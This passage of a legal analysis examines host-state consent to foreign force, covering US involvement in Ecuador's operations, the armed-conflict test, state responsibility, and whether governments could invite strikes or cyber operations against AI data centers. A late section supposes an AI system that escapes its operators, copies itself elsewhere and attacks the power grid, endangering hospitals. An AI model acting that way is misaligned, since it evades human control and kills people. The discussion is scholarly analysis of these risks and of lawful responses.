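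Human Rights Watch also investigated three incidents at sea near the Galápagos Islands, separate from the operation in San Martín. The fishing boat *Fiorella* disappeared on 20 January with eight of its crew. Drones attacked *La Negra Francisca Duarte II* on 17 March and the *Don Maca* on 26 March, and survivors of both attacks said that armed Americans then detained them on a ship. The US defence department denied striking any of the boats. *US/Ecuador*, Human Rights Watch's summary of its findings, concludes that American authorities most likely had some involvement in the attacks or knowledge of them. Ecuador's government has not confirmed that the incidents took place, so it is not known whether it consented to any foreign action.

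### From the June decree to the November pause

In June 2026 Noboa issued a decree that again declared an armed conflict and promised pardons, reduced sentences or amnesties for crimes soldiers and police committed during it. He also authorized help from "allied states" and said foreign troops would go to the most violent provinces. By August American special forces were working in Esmeraldas, on the northern coast, according to the provincial governor, quoted in *US Special Forces Conducting Operations Inside Ecuador* (Anzalone, 2026).

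On 23 September Ecuadorian soldiers killed Carlos Germán Muñoz Jara, known as Charlie, and two of his guards in the coastal province of Manabí. Officials described him as a senior member of Los Choneros with links to Mexico's Jalisco cartel. Ecuador's defence minister said the choice had been "prison or hell" and that this man "didn't make it to prison". *U.S. Troops Are Now Fighting the Drug War on the Ground* (Dubé, 2026) reported that Ecuador had carried out the killing "in cooperation with" Southern Command. The Pentagon said it had taken no part, according to *EE.UU. frenó operaciones militares conjuntas con Ecuador ¿qué pasó?* (Radio Santa Fe, 2026). In a separate operation the next day, about 50 American troops joined more than 300 Ecuadorian police in raids in Guayaquil and other places, and detained over 30 people.

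A State Department spokeswoman said on 25 September that American operations in Ecuador took place at its government's request and under its sovereignty, according to Teleamazonas' *Portavoz de EE.UU.: operaciones en Ecuador se hacen a pedido del Gobierno* (2026). In late November, Correal and Schmitt's *EE. UU. pausa las operaciones militares conjuntas con Ecuador* (2026) revealed that the United States had suspended joint operations in mid-October while it investigated the killing of Muñoz Jara. Investigators wanted to know whether soldiers had killed the suspects while they were in custody and whether American forces had played any role, according to Ecuadorinmediato's *EE. UU. suspende operaciones militares conjuntas con Ecuador mientras investiga operativo* (2026).

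Ecuador did not withdraw its consent. Its interior minister, John Reimberg, said on 25 November that Noboa and Hegseth had agreed on an "action plan" in Quito the week before (Dominican Republic Post, *Ecuador and US review joint military operations, official says*, 2026). Noboa said that American personnel were at the Taura air base for "temporary activities" and that it was not an American base. Grace (2026), in *ECUADOR*, judged the following day that the extent of the cooperation was in doubt.

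### Guatemala's denial

Guatemala agreed to a similar partnership with the United States in May 2026. After the first news reports, its government denied having permitted strikes on its soil, according to Just Security. Consent to training, intelligence and joint patrols does not extend to air strikes. Pakistan's denials were doubtful because its leaders were privately telling the Americans to ignore them. There is no comparable evidence about Guatemala, so the United States should accept its denial and would need either new permission or another legal basis before bombing targets there.

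### The armed conflict threshold

Ecuador gave the permission that Guatemala says it withheld. Whether anyone could lawfully kill gang members from the air also depends on a test from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In 1995, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, the judges held that an armed conflict inside a state requires "protracted armed violence", either between the government and organized armed groups or among such groups. *Consent is Not Enough* (Hathaway, Crootof and colleagues, 2016) documents that courts, military manuals and most scholars have since adopted this test. It has two parts, and a situation must satisfy both.

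**Organization.** The group needs a command structure that could make its members obey the law of armed conflict. Rioters do not have one, and neither do loose networks of dealers who share a name. The same tribunal held in 2005, in a case about Kosovo, that the test depends on organization and intensity, not on the group's motives. A drug gang could therefore become a party to an armed conflict, although most never do.

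**Intensity.** The violence must go beyond riots, banditry and isolated attacks. Later judgments list signs of sufficient intensity, including the number of casualties, the weapons used, how far the clashes spread, whether the government has had to send in its army, whether civilians are fleeing, and whether anyone is besieging or shelling towns. None of these is decisive. In Yemen in 2011, for example, government forces killed demonstrators for months, and armed opposition groups were already fairly well organized, but the US State Department and Human Rights Watch both dated the start of the armed conflict to May, when sustained fighting broke out between rival army units.

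It is uncertain whether the violence of Ecuador's gangs meets the test, but it probably does not. The test covers only fighting between armed forces and organized groups or among such groups, while the country's homicide figures, which resemble those of a war, include every murder. Some of the gangs' violence does resemble fighting. They have used car bombs, and their wars inside prisons killed around 500 inmates between 2021 and 2024. Clashes between Los Choneros and Los Lobos could count even if no soldiers were involved, provided both gangs are organized enough. But extortion and kidnapping do not count, however common they are, and the government reports its own operations largely as arrests and drug seizures.

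The gangs' organization is even harder to assess from outside. Noboa's list of 22 groups ranges from Los Choneros to the Latin Kings, and a finding about one would prove nothing about the others. Just Security points out that the Trump administration has published no information showing that any of the gangs meets either part of the test. One or two of them may, at least in some places and for some months, but the governments that want to use military force should have to show that they do.

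The Border Commands are a better candidate. They grew out of a guerrilla army, have a known leader, and have operated on both sides of the border for years. Ecuador blamed them for an ambush in May 2025 that killed 11 soldiers in the Amazonian province of Orellana. That was a serious military attack, but a single ambush is not protracted violence, and any fighting between the group and Colombia's army does not by itself create an armed conflict with Ecuador. The group is probably organized enough to meet the test, but it is doubtful that the violence inside Ecuador is intense enough.

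The United States was not fighting the Border Commands before March, so whether it joined an armed conflict is a separate question. Under Just Security's analysis, it is a party to one if the Border Commands are an organized armed group, Ecuador was already in an armed conflict with them, and the United States joined on Ecuador's side. Planning a strike with Ecuador's army appears to meet the last condition. But if no armed conflict already existed, one partnered raid did not create one.

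### A strike on a camp

Suppose Ecuador asks the United States to bomb a jungle camp where thirty members of an armed group are asleep. Some guards carry rifles, a hired cook is sleeping in the kitchen, and there is cocaine in a shed. Nobody in the camp is about to attack anyone.

If the fighting with this group has crossed the threshold, the law of armed conflict applies, and the pilots may bomb the sleeping fighters without first offering them a chance to surrender. They may not attack anyone who surrenders. The cook is a civilian. His presence does not make the attack unlawful, but the planners must weigh the expected harm to him against the military advantage and call off the strike if that harm would be excessive. They must also do what is feasible to check that the place is a camp, and choose a weapon and a time that spare civilians. Bombing the cocaine is more controversial. The United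 States holds that it may attack the sources of an enemy's revenue, while many other states and lawyers accept as targets only objects that contribute more directly to the fighting.

Below the threshold of armed conflict, law-enforcement rules apply and the same bombing is unlawful. Even if every man in the camp has committed murder, the state must try to arrest them and may use lethal force only as a last resort, against a grave or imminent threat to life that milder means would not stop. Soldiers who surround the camp may shoot a guard who is raising a rifle at them, but they may not kill the others just because an arrest would be dangerous or the camp is hard to reach. The June strike on Guerrero Flores in Venezuela was probably unlawful by that standard too, unless he posed an immediate danger that neither government has described.

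The dairy farm in San Martín would have been a doubtful target whether or not there was an armed conflict. In an armed conflict, a farm is a civilian object unless the enemy is using it for military purposes. Planners who bomb one by mistake may have a defence if they took proper care beforehand, but that is difficult to claim when the army had searched the farm three days earlier. Outside an armed conflict, soldiers have even less excuse for bombing buildings from which nobody is threatening them. Torture is illegal in war and in peace, so the legality of what the soldiers did to the four workers does not depend on whether there was an armed conflict.

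### Canada and the Oregon occupiers

In January 2016 armed activists led by brothers Ammon and Ryan Bundy occupied the headquarters of a wildlife refuge in Oregon. They claimed to have as many as 100 supporters and said they were willing to die for their cause. Police and federal agents ended the occupation the next month, mostly by arrests, though officers shot one man dead at a roadblock. The US government could not lawfully have sent a drone to bomb the occupiers. Hathaway and colleagues ask what would have happened if President Obama had invited Canada to bomb them.

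Three ordinary rules can combine to let Canada bomb people in Oregon when the United States could not, absurd as that seems. American consent removes the objection that Canada has violated American sovereignty. A state may usually assume that another state's consent is valid, so Canada would not have to check American law. And Canada's human rights duties are weaker outside its borders than inside them. None of these rules is objectionable alone, but together they allow two governments to arrange a killing that neither could carry out at home.

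Under the proposed solution, a host may consent only to force that it could lawfully use itself. The intervening state must decide for itself whether there is an armed conflict, and it may not rely on consent that manifestly breaches the host's human rights obligations. Canada would have seen at once that a few dozen men in a bird sanctuary were not fighting a war, so it could not have relied on the invitation.

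The example is deliberately extreme, but governments do invite foreign troops when there is no armed conflict. During mass protests in March 2011, around 1,500 Saudi and Emirati troops entered Bahrain at its government's request. At least thirty civilians died in the unrest, and a commission of inquiry found that Bahrain's forces had used excessive force in many of the cases.

The principle that a host cannot hand over a power it lacks is sound, and it matches Rule 7 of the Virginia-Georgetown manual. The legal basis offered for the intervening state's duty is weaker. *The Law of Consent-Based Interventions*, written by some of the same scholars for Just Security, derives that duty partly from Article 46 of the Vienna Convention. But that article would not help here, and would not have helped Pakistan, because it does not cover the right to life. The paper also relies on the rules on state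 responsibility, which are a stronger basis because they forbid a state to knowingly help another commit a wrong.

A practical objection is that governments ask for foreign aircraft because their own police cannot reach the gangs, so a rule that bars the aircraft may leave the gangs in charge. Hathaway and colleagues answer that foreign states can still help with law enforcement. In the Guayaquil raids of 24 September, for example, American soldiers took part and the police made more than 30 arrests. Raids are slower than bombing and riskier for the soldiers, but police everywhere face the same drawbacks.

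### Declaring a war on gangs

Most of this argument does not apply to Noboa and Trump if they are right that they are at war. Noboa has declared an armed conflict by decree. The United States designated Los Choneros and Los Lobos as foreign terrorist organizations in September 2025 and has claimed to be in an armed conflict with some of the region's criminal groups.

Whether an armed conflict exists depends on the facts, not on what a government declares. Designating a group as terrorist does not affect the test either. Historically, governments were too reluctant to acknowledge armed conflicts. France in Algeria, Britain in Northern Ireland and Russia in Chechnya all resisted the label because they feared it would give rebels a kind of status. Noboa has the opposite incentive, because calling the violence an armed conflict appears to give his soldiers wider powers to kill.

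Ecuador's Constitutional Court held in several rulings that the government had not supplied enough information to justify its claim that the violence had reached the threshold for an armed conflict. In September 2025 it also struck down a law that let the president declare an internal armed conflict and authorize lethal force that human rights law would forbid. The Court has not ruled on the Border Commands, the group the government said it was attacking in San Martín, so the claim is still open for that group. The claim is much weaker for the gangs, and Human Rights Watch has asked Noboa to reconsider it.

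### Human rights duties abroad

The United States can also reply that it owed the people of San Martín no duties under human rights treaties. It maintains that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the right to life, does not bind it outside its own territory. The Covenant requires each state to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States reads this as covering only people who meet both conditions.

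Most international courts and UN bodies reject that reading and apply the treaties wherever a state has effective control over a place or a person. But Hathaway and colleagues concede that most military action against armed groups abroad would not meet that test. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, because bombing people did not bring them within the attacking states' jurisdiction. On that view, a state owes more to people it arrests than to people it bombs, which is hard to defend in principle.

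Other bodies have gone further. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in 2018 that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad whom its military activities affect directly and foreseeably. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found in 1999 that Cuba had violated the right to life when its fighter jet shot down two unarmed civilian planes over international waters. The Cuban case is the most relevant here because the Commission also hears complaints against the United States.

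This is the most serious of the three replies, but it does not help Ecuador, which has ratified treaties that guarantee the right to life to everyone on its territory. It is also weak where American soldiers help to detain people, as in Guayaquil, because holding someone prisoner is the clearest kind of control. The United States has accepted since 2014 that the UN Convention against Torture binds it in foreign territory where it exercises governmental authority. It has an arguable case under the Covenant for aerial bombing, but it would still have to explain why the customary rule against arbitrary killing should not apply outside its borders.

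### What consent settles between the two governments

The remaining reply is that Ecuador consented, so no one has grounds for complaint. The legal scholar Anders Henriksen comes closest to this view. In a passage that Hathaway and colleagues quote, he argues that valid consent always absolves the intervening state under the law on the resort to force, even if the host could not lawfully have used the same force itself.

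Hathaway and colleagues call this reading of the law problematic, but the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Henriksen's claim in that passage concerns only responsibility under the rules on when a state may use force in another's territory. Even if he is right, a strike could still be an unlawful killing under human rights law. Hathaway and colleagues accept that consent answers the objection about sovereignty, but they also write that an intervening state cannot base its use of force on consent that is a manifest violation of human rights. Taken literally, that second statement would mean that Canada had used unlawful force against the United States by doing what the United States asked.

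Ecuador's invitation means only that Ecuador cannot complain about American aircraft in its airspace. The right to life belongs to the people in the camp, and neither president can give it up for them. Colombia has its own grounds for complaint about San Martín because the four tortured workers were Colombian citizens. An unexploded 500-pound bomb also ended up on Colombian soil, apparently after bouncing about 210 metres across the border, and Noboa's consent did not cover Colombian territory.

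### Which state answers for an unlawful killing

Both states can be responsible for the same death, each for its own conduct. How responsibility divides depends mainly on who pulled the trigger.

If an American aircraft kills people unlawfully, the United States is responsible for its pilots' actions, subject to the dispute over whether its treaty obligations apply abroad. Ecuador is also responsible, even though foreign forces carried out the strike. It has a duty to protect life on its territory, and it breaches that duty if it invites a strike that it could not lawfully have carried out itself.

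If Ecuador's air force or army carries out the strike with American intelligence, Ecuador is the main wrongdoer. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles, the United States is also responsible if it helped knowing the circumstances that made the strike unlawful, and if the strike would also have been unlawful had the United States carried it out. Lawyers disagree about how much the helping state must know and whether it must also intend to assist the unlawful act. An American planner who honestly believed that the farm was a training camp would probably not meet the test, but one who knew what soldiers had found there on 3 March might. Because American responsibility depends on this knowledge, the governments' silence about who knew what protects the United States more than it protects Ecuador.

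Ecuador accepts the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights but the United States does not, so the court can order only Ecuador to pay compensation. A family that wins there will collect from Ecuador, the poorer state, even if the United States chose the target. Prosecuting individuals is also difficult because Ecuador granted immunities to American personnel and Noboa has promised to pardon Ecuadorian personnel. Pardons do not end the state's responsibility, however, and Ecuador's Attorney General has opened an investigation into the torture allegations from San Martín.

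The US Leahy Law generally prohibits the government from assisting foreign military units if it has credible information that they have committed gross human rights violations. The October pause is consistent with that law. It was also sensible under Article 16, because a state that keeps helping after a credible allegation will find it much harder to plead ignorance. If soldiers shot Muñoz Jara and his guards after capturing them, the killings were unlawful whether or not there was an armed conflict. Ecuador would be responsible for them, and the United States would share that responsibility only if its forces had knowingly helped.

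## Could a government invite a strike on a private data center?

Governments have invited foreign forces to attack insurgents, al-Qaida members and suspected drug traffickers, but none is known to have invited an air strike on a company. The idea of bombing data centers, where companies train and run AI systems, comes from a debate about how to stop a dangerous AI project if its owners won't.

### Proposals to destroy data centers

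In March 2023, TIME magazine published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems. He expects AI much smarter than people to kill everyone. He wrote that if a country that had not agreed to the ban was building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

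Readers who discussed the article online disagreed about the word "rogue". One took it to mean a reckless private actor, or even a terrorist cell. Another replied that any such data center would be inside some state's borders unless it was on a ship, and that nobody was likely to gather the money and expertise without that state's acquiescence. Yudkowsky's sentence fits the second reading better, because it begins with a country outside the agreement. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) also imagines a state, North Korea, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data center, which the United States and China destroy with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails. He says he means force by states, which everyone can predict and avoid, and he rejects violence by individuals.

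Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) turned the proposal into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs and monitored any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. The treaty could therefore apply to sites much smaller than those of the leading AI companies.

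Article XII of the draft lets any party to the treaty take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that "a State or other actor" is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. A state that strikes must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended.

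The words "or other actor" would cover a company, but Scher and colleagues wrote the article mainly with defiant states in mind. Their precedents are the Stuxnet worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. All three attacks hit a state's own weapons or nuclear facilities without the host government's consent. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a similar assumption in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which predicts that rival powers will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, if necessary by bombing data centers.

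Under the draft, a cooperative state would deal with its own companies, since each party must forbid the banned work within its jurisdiction and set up an agency to punish people who do it. The draft has no separate procedure for a government that wants to stop a company, cannot do so alone and asks another state for an air strike. No known court ruling or government statement addresses that case either, so any answer has to come from the general rules on consent and from cases about other kinds of target.

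Valid consent from the host would greatly help the state carrying out the strike, which would then not have to justify it as self-defence. Article XII relies on self-defence, which it acknowledges may have to be "pre-emptive". But self-defence normally requires an armed attack, and training an AI system is hard to describe as one, however dangerous the result might be.

### A company that refuses to shut down

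Suppose a company runs a data center on the edge of a city, with 40 people on shift. A regulator orders it to shut down an AI system, and the company ignores the order. The prime minister then asks a neighbouring state's air force to destroy the building that night.

The request is probably valid consent. A prime minister can speak for the state, and this one has named the target and the time. The company's objections do not affect the consent's validity, because the right to keep foreign aircraft out belongs to the state. Few constitutions are likely to let a prime minister bomb a business for defying a regulator, but under existing law that would not necessarily invalidate the consent. The laws that forbid the bombing protect individuals and do not determine who may speak for the state. If states adopted Deeks's duty to inquire, the neighbour would have to ask whether the host could lawfully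 carry out the strike itself, and could not go ahead if the host answered honestly.

The consent would be in doubt if the neighbour had threatened to strike anyway. Yudkowsky wants the great powers to tell a defiant state, "Shut down your datacenter or it will be destroyed". A clear warning may prevent a war, as he argues. But if a government invites a strike only because of such a warning, its consent is void unless the threatened strike would itself have been lawful. A coalition that used threats to enforce its ban could therefore find it hard to rely on consent as well.

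Even with valid consent, the strike would be unlawful because there is no armed conflict. The company has broken the law, but it has not fought anyone, and the 40 technicians, guards and cleaners are not an armed group. Law-enforcement rules therefore apply, and disobeying an order is not an imminent threat to life that would permit lethal force.

Yudkowsky would dispute that last point. He argues that a superintelligent AI might hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it, so waiting for an imminent threat could mean waiting too long. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. A danger of that size, if real, would justify acting well before anyone was about to die, but it would not justify killing the staff here, because the government has several other ways to stop the system.

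Police could get a warrant, enter the building and arrest anyone who obstructed them. A data center would be hard to defend against a government. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes such sites as difficult to hide and built as commercial enterprises, without military threats in mind. If the company's guards fired on the police, officers could fire back to protect life, but that would still not justify bombing everyone inside.

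The government could also order the electricity company to disconnect the site. Most large data centers have diesel generators and enough fuel for a day or more, so police would have to stop fuel deliveries or switch the generators off. Network operators could cut the building's internet cables, which would isolate the system while the computers were still running. These measures might harm hospitals or other customers whose data is in the building, so the government would have to arrange backups first if it had time. Bombing would harm the same customers and kill the staff.

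If local officials did not know which machines to turn off, they could invite foreign engineers to help. Consent to a technical visit raises few of the problems of consent to an air strike, since nobody uses force. Similarly, the MIRI draft would require the host of a suspicious site to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's Executive Council, and both the host and the state that asked for the inspection would have to approve the team. Foreign police could also help if they followed the same rules as the host's own officers.

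Another option depends on who owns the machines. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, points out that operators often have their headquarters in a different country from the building. A government that claims jurisdiction over a data center does not necessarily control it, but the operator's home state also has jurisdiction over the operator and could order it to turn off the machines. If the defiant company only rents computing power, its supplier can cut it off. In 2025, Microsoft remotely ended an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some of its cloud services.

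Disconnecting a data center's power or network could take less time than planning an air strike, and most legal systems let police enter without a warrant in an emergency. These options weaken the best argument for a strike, which is that a dangerous training run might finish while lawyers argued about a warrant. Even if companies will obey only when the threat of force is credible, prison is a credible threat to executives who live in the country, and the MIRI draft allows for severe penalties for prohibited research.

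Inviting the strike would violate the host's duty to protect the lives of the people in the building, and the neighbour's pilots would be killing them unlawfully. The neighbour might reply that its human rights treaties do not apply abroad, but that would not help much if the neighbour knew that the host could not lawfully have bombed the building.

### An empty building

If all 40 people left before the strike, the main objection, based on the right to life, would no longer apply. A government has much more freedom to destroy property than to kill.

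The closest precedent is a May 2012 raid in Somalia. The Somali government let the European Union's anti-piracy force attack pirate bases on its coast, as Hathaway and colleagues recount. A helicopter crew fired on boats and supplies on a beach, and the EU said it had hurt nobody. The Security Council had also authorized the raid, so Somalia's consent was not the only legal basis for it. The pirates were also using the boats for violent crimes, whereas a company's servers may serve thousands of lawful customers.

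Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in March 2026 showed that the effects of a strike can spread well beyond the site. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes devastating fires and power outages at the sites in the United Arab Emirates, and further damage as firefighters fought the flames. People in the country lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and service was still disrupted eleven days later. An accidental fire at a Strasbourg data center in 2021 knocked out more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. An attack on a data center that a hospital or water company relied on could kill people far from the building. A government that could foresee those deaths would be responsible for failing to prevent them.

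The government would also have to make sure the building was empty. Data centers run around the clock, and a security guard or maintenance contractor might stay behind after an evacuation. Someone who refuses to leave still has a right to life, so police would have to remove them before the strike.

If police can clear the building, though, they can usually turn off the computers, and the owner would then have a strong claim that destroying the site was unnecessary. An invited strike on an empty data center is easiest to defend if nobody can safely reach the equipment, for instance because of mines or a chemical leak, and the government cannot cut the power from outside. In that case the strike could be lawful, although the government might still owe the owner compensation.

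### A site held by an armed group

A government might also be unable to reach a data center because an armed group controls the surrounding district. Losing the district would not by itself end the government's power to consent, as Mali's invitation to France illustrates.

Armed guards at a data center do not create an armed conflict, and neither does a standoff in which nobody fires, but a serious battle might. Hathaway and colleagues cite a 1997 Argentine case in which the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that about thirty hours of fighting between the army and an insurgent group was intense enough to count as an armed conflict. That is a very short time, and few lawyers would set the threshold lower.

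If the police try to arrest the guards and meet resistance, they may use more force as the danger to life grows, and the fighting may eventually become an armed conflict. Hathaway and colleagues stress that the law of armed conflict does not apply retroactively to the first operation. A government therefore could not start with an air strike and justify it by the battle that followed.

The European Court of Human Rights considered how far a state may go in bombing its own territory in *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005). In February 2000, several hundred Chechen fighters entered the village of Katyr-Yurt, and Russian aircraft dropped heavy unguided bombs on it. One exploded near the minibus in which Zara Isayeva and her family were fleeing, killing her son and three of her nieces. The court held that Russia had violated the right to life because the army had expected the fighters to come to the village,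 and may even have encouraged them to, but had not warned the villagers.

The judges accepted that the fighting in Chechnya could justify sending in the army with combat aircraft. But they held that using such bombs in a populated area, "outside wartime and without prior evacuation of the civilians", was incompatible with the care they expected of a law-enforcement body. Hathaway and colleagues think Chechnya was almost certainly in an armed conflict at the time, but Russia had not declared a state of emergency or suspended any of its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court therefore judged the bombing by normal peacetime standards.

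Under *Isayeva*, a European government might have to meet a standard close to the peacetime one even if a group had taken control of the data center by fighting. It would have to warn the 40 staff, give them a real chance to leave, and choose a weapon suited to one building. Those duties would still apply if it invited a foreign air force, because they cover the planning of the operation as well as the attack. The government would have to make these precautions conditions of its consent, and it could not leave the choice of bomb to the visiting pilots.

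### When a data center is a military target

If there is an armed conflict, the pilots may attack the fighters who guard the data center. The building itself is protected as a civilian building, and it loses that protection only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose (meaning its intended future use), and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

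Lawyers applied this test to the attacks Iran carried out after the United States and Israel went to war with it in February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged, possibly by a drone that landed nearby. UNIDIR called this the first documented case of an armed force deliberately targeting commercial data centers. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran a few days later.

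Iranian state television said the purpose of the strikes was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Just Security points out that an attacker must find out what a building is used for before attacking it, not afterward. If there is doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian. A contract between Amazon and the American military would not be enough to justify a strike, because the particular building had to be serving military operations. There is no public evidence that it was. The United States generally requires its cloud suppliers to keep government data on American territory or on its own bases, which makes it less likely that these sites were storing American military data.

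Moffet and Travers go further and call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. They conclude that attacking data centers is "generally prohibited". That is true of ordinary data centers, but too broad if they mean that the law gives data centers special protection. Just Security argues that the required contribution to military action is fairly low, and that a data center running military AI or storing intelligence would meet it. The more cautious position, that the Iranian attacks were unlawful unless Iran had good evidence of military use, seems right. Iran has not published any such evidence.

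The same definition applies to fighting between a government and an armed group. If the group used the data center to guide drones or analyse surveillance of the army, the building would be a military target. It could also become one if fighters were shooting from it. But if they were only guarding it while the company's engineers trained a commercial AI system inside, the computers would not be contributing to the fighting. The government might have strong reasons to stop that training, but doing so would not give it a military advantage over the group. To treat the computers as a target, it would need evidence that the group planned to use the finished system in its attacks. According to Just Security, having trained a military system in the past does not make a data center a target if it no longer supports that system.

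Many data centers store military and civilian data on machines in the same building. Most lawyers accept that military use can make the whole building a target, but they disagree about whether damage to the civilian machines inside counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel do not count it, while the International Committee of the Red Cross and many lawyers do and would require the attacker to weigh it against the military advantage. Moffet and Travers think that an attack on a shared data center could be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the servers that hold military data. The expected military advantage may also be small if the group has copies of its data elsewhere.

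Every view requires the planners to weigh the likely deaths of any civilians among the 40 people on shift. Civilians can lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and UNIDIR leaves open whether keeping a dual-use data center running could amount to that. An engineer who guides the group's drones from the building probably takes a direct part, but a cleaner or a technician who replaces broken disks for all the customers does not. A strike would be much easier to justify if it came after a warning and when few staff were present.

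### An AI system out of human control

Now suppose that an AI system in the data center has escaped its operators' control and is attacking the electricity network. Hospitals will lose power within hours, and officials have good evidence that hundreds of people will die. The operators cannot shut the system down.

The law of armed conflict probably does not apply, because an AI system acting without people is not an organized armed group. States could change that law. Under the law-enforcement rules, however, there would now be a grave and imminent threat to life, which there was not when the company had only ignored an order.

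The government might have a duty to act. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that states are responsible for protecting people from being killed or harmed by AI, just as they are for protecting them from violence by private actors, and that failing to protect civilians may in some cases violate international law. But a duty to save people in hospitals would not automatically permit the government to kill people in a data center.

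Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a similar choice on 15 February 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people on the ground. Parliament had passed the law after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Court held that shooting down a plane with innocent passengers and crew on board would treat them as mere objects in an operation to save others, which violated their human dignity and right to life.

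The judges rejected arguments by the law's supporters that the passengers were going to die anyway or had accepted the risk by boarding. They reasoned that a person's life has the same protection however short it is likely to be, and that it was unrealistic to say passengers consent to being shot down. They also doubted that officials on the ground could know enough about what was happening on board in the few minutes available.

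The Court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers, or nobody at all. Attackers can avoid being shot down by giving up their plan, so the state holds them responsible for their own choice. The Court still rejected the law in those cases, because the constitution did not then allow the armed forces to use military weapons for such a purpose. In 2012 the full Court relaxed that restriction for exceptional disasters.

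By this reasoning, a German government could not bomb the data center while innocent staff were trapped inside, even to save many more people elsewhere, so it could not invite a foreign air force to do it either. Staff who had deliberately set the system to attack the power network would be in the same position as the hijackers, but most of the 40 people would not. Even an engineer who had wrongly ignored the shutdown order would not necessarily have chosen to attack anyone.

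Some states would allow more. The German ruling interprets only Germany's constitution, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted that a rescue may put innocent people at serious risk. *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011) concerned the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre, where armed militants held more than 900 people hostage. Security forces pumped in a gas to disable the militants, and more than 120 hostages died. The court accepted the decision to use the gas, partly because it left the hostages a high chance of survival, but found that Russia had planned the evacuation and medical care badly. Bombing a room of technicians would leave them almost no chance of survival, so even this more permissive case is a weak basis for the strike.

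The German judges did not decide whether a person might have to be sacrificed to prevent an attack aimed at destroying the state and its legal order, because the aviation law dealt with lesser dangers. An AI system that threatened to kill everyone in the country would raise that question directly. The staff would be among the people it was about to kill, which makes the strike easier to defend morally, but the judges had already rejected the argument that the passengers could be shot down because they would probably die anyway.

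In practice, a few hours should be enough to avoid the dilemma, because police can usually evacuate a building, unlike an airliner in flight. The government would have to use the time to get people out while electricity and network companies tried to isolate the site. If the site could not be isolated, the government could lawfully invite a strike on the evacuated building, and its case would be much stronger than in the example of a company that merely disobeyed. If a few people could not get out, a strike would be unlawful under the German approach and very hard to justify under the European Convention.

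The strike would also have to work. An AI system able to escape its operators might have copied itself to other data centers, possibly in other countries. Killing people or destroying valuable property to eliminate one of several copies would not protect the hospitals. Yudkowsky similarly thinks bans must be effective everywhere, because an AI can do as much harm from a data center in another country. The officials who request the strike would need evidence that the system was still confined to the site, and the company's own engineers might be the only people who could supply it.

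### Consent to a cyber operation

The host government could ask a foreign state to disable the computers remotely instead of bombing them. States disagree about whether a cyber operation that causes no physical damage violates the sovereignty of the state where the computers are. France has said it can, while the United Kingdom has said international law contains no specific rule against it. If the host consents to the operation, it and the foreign state do not have to settle that question.

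Ukraine, Lithuania and Albania have already invited US Cyber Command teams to search for intruders on networks in their countries. Those were mostly the governments' own networks, however. The host may need a court order before anyone can tamper with a company's machines in a private data center. As with an air strike, it should not be able to avoid that requirement by asking a foreign agency to do the work.

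Permission to "stop the system" would be too vague. The consent should specify which machines the foreign agency may enter, whether it may copy or delete data, and whether it may damage equipment. Permission to switch off an AI program would not include permission to read other customers' files. These limits matter because malicious software can spread. Stuxnet was designed for an Iranian nuclear site but infected computers in many other countries. The host's consent would not cover machines outside its territory, nor would it waive foreign governments' rights over data stored in the building.

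A cyber operation can also kill. If the foreign agency turned off the cooling or fire-suppression systems while people were inside, it could start a fire as dangerous as one caused by a drone, and the same law-enforcement rules would apply as for a bombing. An operation that only stopped the computers would be much easier to justify, as long as nobody's life depended on the services they ran.

During an armed conflict, an attacker may have to use a cyber operation instead of a physical attack if that is feasible. Just Security explains that, in the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross, planners should consider whether a cyber operation could block military access to the data or disable particular servers. The argument is stronger outside an armed conflict, because a government must then use milder means if they will work. A limited cyber shutdown under a court order is probably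 the easiest to make lawful of all the operations a host might invite against a defiant company. It may not work against an AI system that is good at defending itself, in which case cutting the power would be more reliable.

### Consent given in advance by treaty

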